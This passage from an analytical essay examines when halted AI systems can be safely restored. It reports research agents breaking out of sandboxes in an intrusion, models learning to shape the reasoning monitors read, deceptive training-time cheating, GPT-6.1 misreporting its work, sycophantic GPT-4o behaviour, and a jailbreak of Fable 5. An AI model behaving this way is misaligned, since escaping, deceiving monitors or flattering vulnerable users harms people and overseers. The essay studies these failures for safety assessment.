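Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand and failure so far. For the same confidence, the system needs 6,635 demands in total if it has failed once and 8,402 if it has failed twice. If it first fails on demand 1,000, it needs 5,635 more demands without a failure, which is a harder test than the original 4,602. If it first fails on the last of those 4,602 demands, it needs only 2,033 more, so the second test is easier than the first.

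Littlewood and Wright did not think this was cautious enough. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 still has a 1 per cent doubt, and nothing in that statement limits how high the rate could be if the doubt is justified. They preferred to require a high probability that the system will get through a given number of future demands without failing, which takes the doubt into account. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test longer. If the requirement is a 99 per cent chance of 46 demands without a failure, the first test is again 4,602 demands long, but a failure on the last of them leads to a second test of 4,627.

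The same reasoning applies to the AI system that failed once in 10,000 sessions. If the failure came at the end of those sessions and stays in the record, the first of the two rules requires about 37,000 further clean sessions for 95 per cent confidence, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three.

Neither rule gives the repair any credit. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and that it may have contributed very little. They concede that the rules are too lenient in one respect, because they make no allowance for a repair that leaves the system worse.

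Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest a middle course in which an assessor can claim with some confidence that the repaired system is no worse than the old one. The remaining doubt should reflect how often comparable repairs have made systems less reliable. AI companies could count how often their own patches have done so. Without that count, the 30 per cent doubt in the example is a guess, though not a wild one, since Yin and colleagues found that at least 15 to 24 per cent of fixes to operating systems were incorrect.

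The kind of failure that ended the run can also matter a great deal. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. The monitor runs without error for long enough to give an assessor 95 per cent confidence in it, then makes one mistake. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never makes that kind of mistake, this one is strong evidence that the monitor is not good, and in the most cautious analysis no finite number of clean decisions restores the lost confidence. If the assessor can justify assuming that even good monitors make each kind of mistake at some minimum rate, the number is finite, but it can still be about a thousand times larger than for an assessor who records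 only that a failure occurred.

Operators of an AI agent face a similar choice about what to record. An agent that wrongly refuses a task and one that attacks a stranger's computer have each failed once, but the attack should cast far more doubt on whether the agent has been repaired.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

Suppose a single failure would do as much harm as 10,000 days (about 27 years) of service would do good. By the earlier calculation, restoration is worthwhile once the chance that the patch did nothing falls below one in 10,000. That takes about 84,000 clean sessions, or just over eight days of normal use.

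Eight days is far too few because the calculation assumes that either the fault is gone or the system fails as often as before. That assumption did no harm when the stakes were low. However, a patch might have made the failure rarer, say one in a million sessions. At that rate, the system would get through 84,000 sessions without a failure 92 per cent of the time, so the clean record would hardly count against this possibility. At 10,000 sessions a day, the system would fail about once in 100 days.

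*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, began a line of work on this problem now known as conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "a 70 per cent chance that the fault is gone". They then calculate the result for every set of detailed beliefs consistent with those statements and use the worst one.

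In the example, the operators would keep their 30 per cent doubt but no longer claim to know the failure rate after a bad patch. After n clean sessions, the most damaging possibility is a rate slightly above 1/n. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure by now, and a much lower one would do less harm. The table gives the largest loss from one failure at which restoration is still worthwhile under each of the two calculations.

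| Clean sessions | Limit if a bad patch leaves the old rate | Limit if a bad patch could leave any rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 days' benefit | 7 days' benefit |
| 30,000 | 48 days' benefit | 22 days' benefit |
| 100,000 | About 51,000 days' benefit | 73 days' benefit |

The tolerable loss in the last column grows only in proportion to the number of clean sessions. To tolerate a failure that wipes out 10,000 days of benefit, the operators would need almost 14 million clean sessions, or nearly four years of normal use.

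One objection is that nobody really believes the worst case, because the most damaging rate changes as the clean record grows and no assessor could have settled on it in advance. Salako and Muhammad accept this, but reply that an assessor could have held those beliefs, since the stated evidence doesn't exclude them. That seems right, but operators often know something about what a half-working patch would do, and they can use it to reach a figure between the two columns. They can't reasonably use the middle column for a catastrophe just because it is simpler.

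The figures in the last column also depend on the 70 per cent chance that the fault has gone entirely. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an assessor without such a belief, who is 99 per cent sure that an old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90 per cent sure that its replacement is no worse. After 1,000 clean tests of the replacement, the worst-case expected failure rate is 0.00104. After 10,000 it is about 0.001, and further testing can never bring it below that. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50 per cent chance of being perfect, the same 10,000 tests bring the rate down to 0.000037.

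Some AI repairs could plausibly be perfect. If engineers remove an agent's permission to delete files, the agent may well have no chance of deleting one. A perfect repair is much less plausible with retraining, because a model's outputs are partly random and retraining usually makes a bad output unlikely but not impossible.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that starting from what assessors believed about the old system can be too optimistic, even if they are certain that the new one is better. Suppose a repair cuts a failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The old fault would almost certainly have shown up in 10,000 sessions, but the remaining one has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden, so a clean record is less informative about the improved system.

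Early in a system's life, the main risk is that the case for its safety is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per use. If the claim is wrong, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. That makes the overall risk about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the 1 per cent doubt. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change the risk. An AI company preparing a relaunch would find it more useful to have outsiders look for mistakes in its argument.

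Operators have a further reason to wait when a failure could be irreversible, such as a leaked database or a death. They can still restore the system next week, but if they restore it now and it fails, they cannot undo the harm, or learn from the first failure and halt again before much harm is done. They should therefore want a clear margin over break-even before restoring, and a barrier that limits the damage will usually be worth more to them than another month of clean sessions.

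### What a clean session is worth for an AI system

All these calculations assume that sessions are independent and typical of how the system will be used after relaunch. Both assumptions are often false for AI sessions.

The first assumption is that the runs are independent. If 300 employees run a patched agent 100 times each, the operators have 30,000 clean sessions. But each employee may give the agent much the same work every time, and whether the agent can fail may depend entirely on the kind of work. The operators would then have evidence about 300 cases, and could conclude from the rule of three only that the fault probably affects fewer than 1 per cent of users. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

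Salako and Muhammad found that when their assessor doubted that outcomes were independent, worst-case confidence rose with the first clean results but later fell, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run can suggest that conditions have been unusually easy, and an unreliable system can keep running cleanly while those conditions last.

The way a system is used also changes after a relaunch. Suppose an agent fails only when it encounters an expired password, which happens in 1 per cent of the company's own sessions but 10 per cent of its customers'. The failure rate will be ten times higher after release, even though the agent is the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much an old record is worth in a new setting, using the example of a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor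 in the example was 90 per cent sure that summer was no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 trouble-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving was worth less and less. An AI system that moves from a few vetted users to the public will probably face more dangerous conditions, so its old record should count for even less.

Operators can get the same evidence from fewer runs by making the test harder than real use. If the fault appears only with expired passwords, and 1 per cent of sessions involve one, then an overall rate of one in 10,000 means one failure in every 100 such sessions. About 300 clean runs with expired passwords would then rule out the old rate with the same confidence as 30,000 clean ordinary sessions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao set out two conditions for this kind of argument. The testers must have correctly identified the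 dangerous situations, and each situation must be as likely to cause a failure in the test as in use. A model that recognises a test and behaves better breaks the second condition.

A count of trouble-free ordinary sessions is almost worthless as evidence that a system can withstand adversaries. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards were looking for a weakness, and people who do that try variations until something works. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might turn up once in a billion ordinary sessions, but after somebody finds and shares it, thousands of people can use it every day. Operators who worry about misuse learn more from how long skilled attackers have tried and failed, and under what conditions.

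Finally, a patch changes the system that produced the record. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates. If a company relaunches a model and then adjusts the model's instructions every week, no version builds up a long record. But starting from zero after every change is also impractical. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) make this point in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* about driverless cars, which also change constantly. A company can reduce the problem by leaving the relaunched version alone until it has the record it needs.

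### Failures that nobody counts

A session without an alert is evidence of trouble-free running only if a failure would have been noticed. If a monitor catches half of all failures, 30,000 sessions without an alert provide only as much evidence as 15,000 sessions in which every failure would be caught, so the operators need 60,000 to rule out the old failure rate. An evaluator that overrates the system is a bigger problem, because running more sessions may not correct the error.

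*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, November 2026) reports a simulation of this problem for agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. The decision resembles the one about a patch, because somebody has to judge from scores whether the changed system is good enough to keep.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates. Each update was equally likely to raise the agent's true score by 0.25 or lower it by 0.10. Two rules for adopting updates each required statistical confidence that the score had risen by at least 0.05. The naive rule used the evaluator's scores without adjustment. The guarded rule compared the evaluator with a more trusted scoring method on a separate sample, then subtracted a cautious estimate of how much the evaluator overstated scores.

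When the evaluator was accurate, or added 0.10 to the updated agent's score, neither rule adopted a harmful update. When it added 0.25, the naive rule adopted at least one in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, while the guarded rule still adopted none. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the naive rule seems to have failed in almost every campaign where it could. Giving it sixteen times as much data made no difference. A harmful update appears to have no effect when 0.10 is added to its score, but appears to be an improvement of 0.15 when 0.25 is added.

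With 5,000 observations in each sample, the guarded rule adopted only 53 to 76 per cent of the good updates, though with 20,000 it adopted them all. The rule also depended on measuring the evaluator's optimism in the right conditions. In a second experiment, the evaluator overstated performance by 0.25, but the comparison sample showed only 0.05, and the guarded rule adopted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

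No real agent took part, and the results follow almost directly from the numbers Lonkar chose, so they don't show how optimistic real evaluators are. But they show that a modest bias can be harmless up to a point and disastrous beyond it. Lonkar also warns that a rare catastrophe may barely change an average score, and recommends separate limits for such events.

Before a relaunch, operators could estimate what share of failures a monitor misses by planting known failures among the session records and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 out of 60, they should count 100 clean sessions as roughly 75. But if the planted failures come from incidents that engineers used to tune the monitor, it will look better than it is, as the evaluator did in Lonkar's second experiment.

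## Users who want the old system back

Operators who miss failures will overestimate a system's safety, and user complaints can make this error worse because most are about what a halt took away. Users notice immediately when they lose a feature, and they complain. But the people who would be harmed by its return are scattered among millions of others, and often neither they nor the operator knows they are at risk.

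OpenAI heard mostly from the first group in 2025. In April it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and never restored the update. In August it withdrew GPT-4o altogether, but soon brought it back for paying users.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, staff had noticed a problem, and they edited the system prompt that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

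OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test, which measured how a small number of users liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

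OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), three employees say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific diagnosis as well as a general feeling that something was wrong.

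The A/B test was a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model because it relied on users' approval, which had helped to cause the fault during training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

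OpenAI promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small changes. Testing for sycophancy would not have been hard, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. In an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, estimates the computing cost of checking at less than $10.

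The version OpenAI restored had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those included the restored version, which dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

About a month of use was weak evidence that the March version was safe. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

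By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. He had begun talking to it about suicide in March, before the April update was released to the public. If the allegation is true, the hazard existed before the update, so rolling the update back could not have removed it.

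### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that users had no transition period, and that one aim of GPT-5 was to spare them a confusing menu of models. The next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, the menu included GPT-4o by default for all paying users.

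OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, so it may not count as a halt in the sense used here. But the company had written days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The withdrawal reduced people's exposure to this known fault until OpenAI brought the model back.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. These are good reasons for wanting the model, but they are unrelated to whether it had become safer. If the withdrawal counts as a halt, the return was premature on the evidence OpenAI has published.

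After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The case for restoring GPT-4o would have been considerably stronger if this safeguard had been in place and tested on the day the model came back.

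Usage was also a questionable guide to how long the model should stay available. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this does not show that the chatbot harmed them. Even so, an operator cannot take heavy use as a sign that a model is good for its users.

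### Why the harm is harder to see

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 a year have a serious mental-health crisis. The operator brings back a popular feature, which causes crises in another 200 people a year, but nobody can tell which 200. The weekly count rises from about 19 to about 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users who missed the feature would have told the operator within a day of its removal, but even if the operator recorded every crisis, it would typically need several months to be confident that the crisis rate had changed.

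The protests over GPT-4o show how few people it takes to make a loss visible. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. Many more people complained elsewhere, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions one Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes. But OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 people. Most of them may have come to no harm from any model, and only some had access to GPT-4o. Still, OpenAI could read the protesters' posts immediately but had to build new ways of finding the users showing these signs.

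Users harmed by a model may appear satisfied with it. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's answer that confirms their delusion, and someone who has come to depend on the chatbot has the strongest reason to protest its removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that happened with GPT-4o, some of the demand for its return was a sign of the hazard. But it would be wrong to assume this of any particular user, and a count of protests can't separate users affected this way from people who simply found the model useful.

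### The evidence for relaxing restrictions

OpenAI had made ChatGPT more cautious with people in distress, and some users found GPT-5 cold. Altman acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people with no mental-health problems. On 14 October 2025 he announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". ChatGPT would get more personality, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from about December, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). OpenAI was then facing scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, 2025).

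OpenAI published the supporting figures 13 days later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They concern an update to GPT-5 that OpenAI installed on 3 October, so the company may well have had them when Altman made his announcement. Outsiders had to rely on his statement until the figures came out at the end of the month.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired responses in actual use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired responses to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Score on automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
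|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The automated scores are the most impressive, but those for severe symptoms and emotional reliance probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these two tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond well, then ran the August version on them retrospectively. A model will score badly on a test made from its own failures or those of similar models. Hard cases chosen without regard to how any model had answered would have given a fairer comparison.

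The clinicians' comparison is more informative about GPT-4o and shows a smaller improvement. GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, which is still about three for every five. The clinicians found these judgements difficult and agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Adler objected that OpenAI had given no historical figures for how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI did compare the old and new models' answers, which is evidence of a repair. But it published nothing on how users fared afterwards, so we don't know whether the better answers helped them.

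Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the newer model was better at detecting mental-health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted, after the Raine family sued, that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. It reported that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult ones.

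All these results describe ChatGPT before the relaxation. A model that discourages emotional reliance may do so less well once its developer makes it warmer or lets it act as a friend, so OpenAI needed to repeat the tests on each warmer version. It said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. The evidence reasonably supported letting most adults choose a friendlier tone, as long as those tests came first. Its support for allowing erotica was much weaker, because erotica was likely to deepen the attachments that had worried OpenAI.

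### What OpenAI relaxed, postponed and retired

Users got a friendlier ChatGPT, but the plan for erotica had a different outcome. Users could choose among personalities, and the later versions GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI had banned erotic uses of its models in 2021. Adler recalls that a customer's role-playing game had been producing sexual stories, some of which involved children. He says OpenAI imposed the ban mainly to protect people who were forming intense attachments to chatbots, because it lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely. An "adult mode" would lift this restriction after more than four years, and the company had to show that it now had those tools.

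The most important one, a system for estimating users' ages, did not work well enough. The Decoder reports that it mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With some 100 million under-age users a week, that could have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

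OpenAI missed its December date and then postponed the feature again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. It shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026 and still had no launch date in September, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported. Altman had announced the relaxation before the tools were ready, but the company tested them before it gave anyone access. It stopped partly because of the test results and partly because some investors thought the likely revenue too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

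OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving users 15 days' notice. When OpenAI restored the model earlier, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI explained that newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It did not cite safety, and it kept to the condition Altman had set in August, which was about usage.

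Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1 per cent was about 100,000 people. Some of them built their own substitutes through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs use its models. GPT-4o remained available there, and business customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT switches sensitive conversations to another model, but this would not necessarily protect people using a home-made version. Withdrawing a model can therefore move its most attached users to substitutes over which the operator has less control.

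### Replika and Bing in 2023

Replika, an app in which people create an AI companion, had faced a similar protest in February 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play. Lai reviews research on the reaction, including a case study in which users described the change as their companion's death and felt grief and betrayal. In March the company restored the feature for users who had joined before 1 February, but not for newcomers.

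Restoring erotic role-play only to earlier users was a sensible way to make up for a loss, since newcomers had never had the feature. But it was a poor way to limit emotional dependence, because these users had had the most time to become attached, and those who protested hardest may have been the most dependent.

Microsoft restored long conversations with its Bing chatbot more gradually. After the chatbot was added to the search engine in February 2023, it sometimes threatened people during long conversations, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It raised the limits to six and 60 four days later, and in several steps to 30 and 300 by June. Because the problems arose in long conversations, each increase added only a little risk, and Microsoft could see how the chatbot behaved before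 the next one.

### What complaints are good evidence of

The people who protested the removal of GPT-4o had suffered a real loss. About 27 per cent of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and asked for the option to use the earlier model again.

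Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system they relied on, which she called "the loss of a relationship". She thought a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. A halt can itself be dangerous. Adler mentions a 35-year-old man who killed himself after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he had called his "beloved". His case is a reason for operators to plan support for attached users before they withdraw a model, although one case cannot establish what caused his death.

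Complaints can also show that a halt was poorly targeted. The August withdrawal took GPT-4o from novelists and office workers as well as from people at risk, and gave none of them time to prepare. Lai found that forced loss of choice was closely associated with protests framed in terms of users' rights. Several weeks' notice would have met some of these objections without keeping the model available indefinitely. Switching only sensitive conversations to a safer model was better targeted, but it also caused a dispute because users could not decline the switch.

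Users can't tell an operator how the model responds to other people. A novelist may be right that GPT-4o writes better dialogue than GPT-5, but can't know how it answers a stranger who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. To find that out, OpenAI had clinicians review more than 1,800 responses from its new and older models before it published its October figures. If it had commissioned even a small part of that review before bringing GPT-4o back in August, it would have had some evidence about which conversations the old model should not handle.

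## Ending a pause under commercial and political pressure

Companies and governments, as well as users, push for early restoration. When a company pauses its training, its rivals continue, and a government that halts a domestic model holds back its own industry. Both pressures applied in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and a US government order took two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks.

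### OpenAI's pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents and halted much of its research. It blocked the ExploitGym test and at first cut off all outside network access for the environments where models ran code. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research prototypes behind the intrusion. They missed one version, which OpenAI found and shut down on 29 July.

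According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed its workloads (training runs, tests and other jobs) one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

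A second reason for caution emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI therefore paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

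The two reasons require different evidence before a restart. If the hazard was the prototypes' tendency to break out, OpenAI had to show that it had closed the routes they used and that later models lacked this tendency. Astra's skill at hacking was not a fault that engineers could remove, so OpenAI had to show that it could contain a model with that skill.

The review of individual workloads was a clear improvement on OpenAI's approach in early July, when it blocked only the weaknesses it knew about and agents soon found another. In August it set general requirements, including that a single compromised workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet. This kind of requirement gives some protection against undiscovered weaknesses. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

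### The restart conditions

On 18 August OpenAI said that it was using smaller training runs and tests to assess its models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run. Some of its published requirements were more precise than others.

| Requirement | What OpenAI specified | What the public could check before the restart |
|---|---|---|
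| Isolation | Stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and layered network controls | Only the description |
| Monitoring | Automated monitors on all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity | The rule, but not how many alerts there were or how staff handled them |
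| Alignment | Stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training | No pass mark, and no results for Astra until September |

The monitoring rule would be the easiest to make checkable. OpenAI could regularly publish the number of top-priority alerts, how many of those alerts staff dismissed in time, and how many led to a pause.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the company did so after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. This is a weaker claim than saying the requirements worked. The announcement included no results from the smaller runs or from attacks on the hardened environment.

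It did include encouraging results for Astra, such as refusing 91.5 per cent of hacking requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But these results were for Astra as it was at the time, and the restarted run was for future versions. Reinforcement learning can make a model worse. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main prototype. Good results before a run are therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave during it, and OpenAI had to rely on monitoring to notice a change.

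That monitoring may become less effective as training continues. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their private reasoning, which its monitors read. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had restarted. Monitors can still catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not give the limit.

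The rules for who could approve a restart also seem to have been unfinished. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its incident plan, including the rules for who could stop a run or approve restarting one. Two days later it restarted its largest run. The company's existing safety committees had reviewed the repairs, so the decision had some oversight.

As with OpenAI's earlier restoration of its long-running model, outsiders can't tell whether this restart was premature. They had more evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing on 3 September, because the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had tested it. But six days later, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment tests to say more about their limits.

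### What the pause cost

OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave few figures. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the inference (the computing used to run a model rather than update it) that it covered. If inference takes up half the computing in a training run, monitoring makes the whole run about 10 per cent more expensive.

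*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of delay. If the largest training run stopped soon after 20 July, it was idle for a little over five weeks. Work on products and some other research continued throughout.

Not pausing might also have hurt OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The pause also did not put OpenAI far behind. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

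### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on how it reported its work to users. It had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy.

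The cancellation shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a launch because of its own test results, at least when it already had a strong model on sale. It came a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, but the timing does not mean that the run produced GPT-6.1 or its faults.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company promised better results on demanding tasks with less output. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports stricter cyber safeguards, which could interfere with some legitimate security research.

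A model can refuse to help criminals and still exceed its authority or misreport its work, so safeguards against hacking requests do not show that OpenAI had fixed the faults Jain described. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company examined at least one kind of dishonesty. The most direct evidence of a repair would be the scores of both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

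### The halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The halt of Anthropic's models began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to say that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Amazon is both a competitor of Anthropic and its main cloud provider. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the researchers had found only a narrow way round the safeguards, but the Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as abroad (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a source familiar with the company, and did so by withdrawing both models from everyone.

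The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. It also reports that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Without that, the company could not know exactly what evidence would end the halt.

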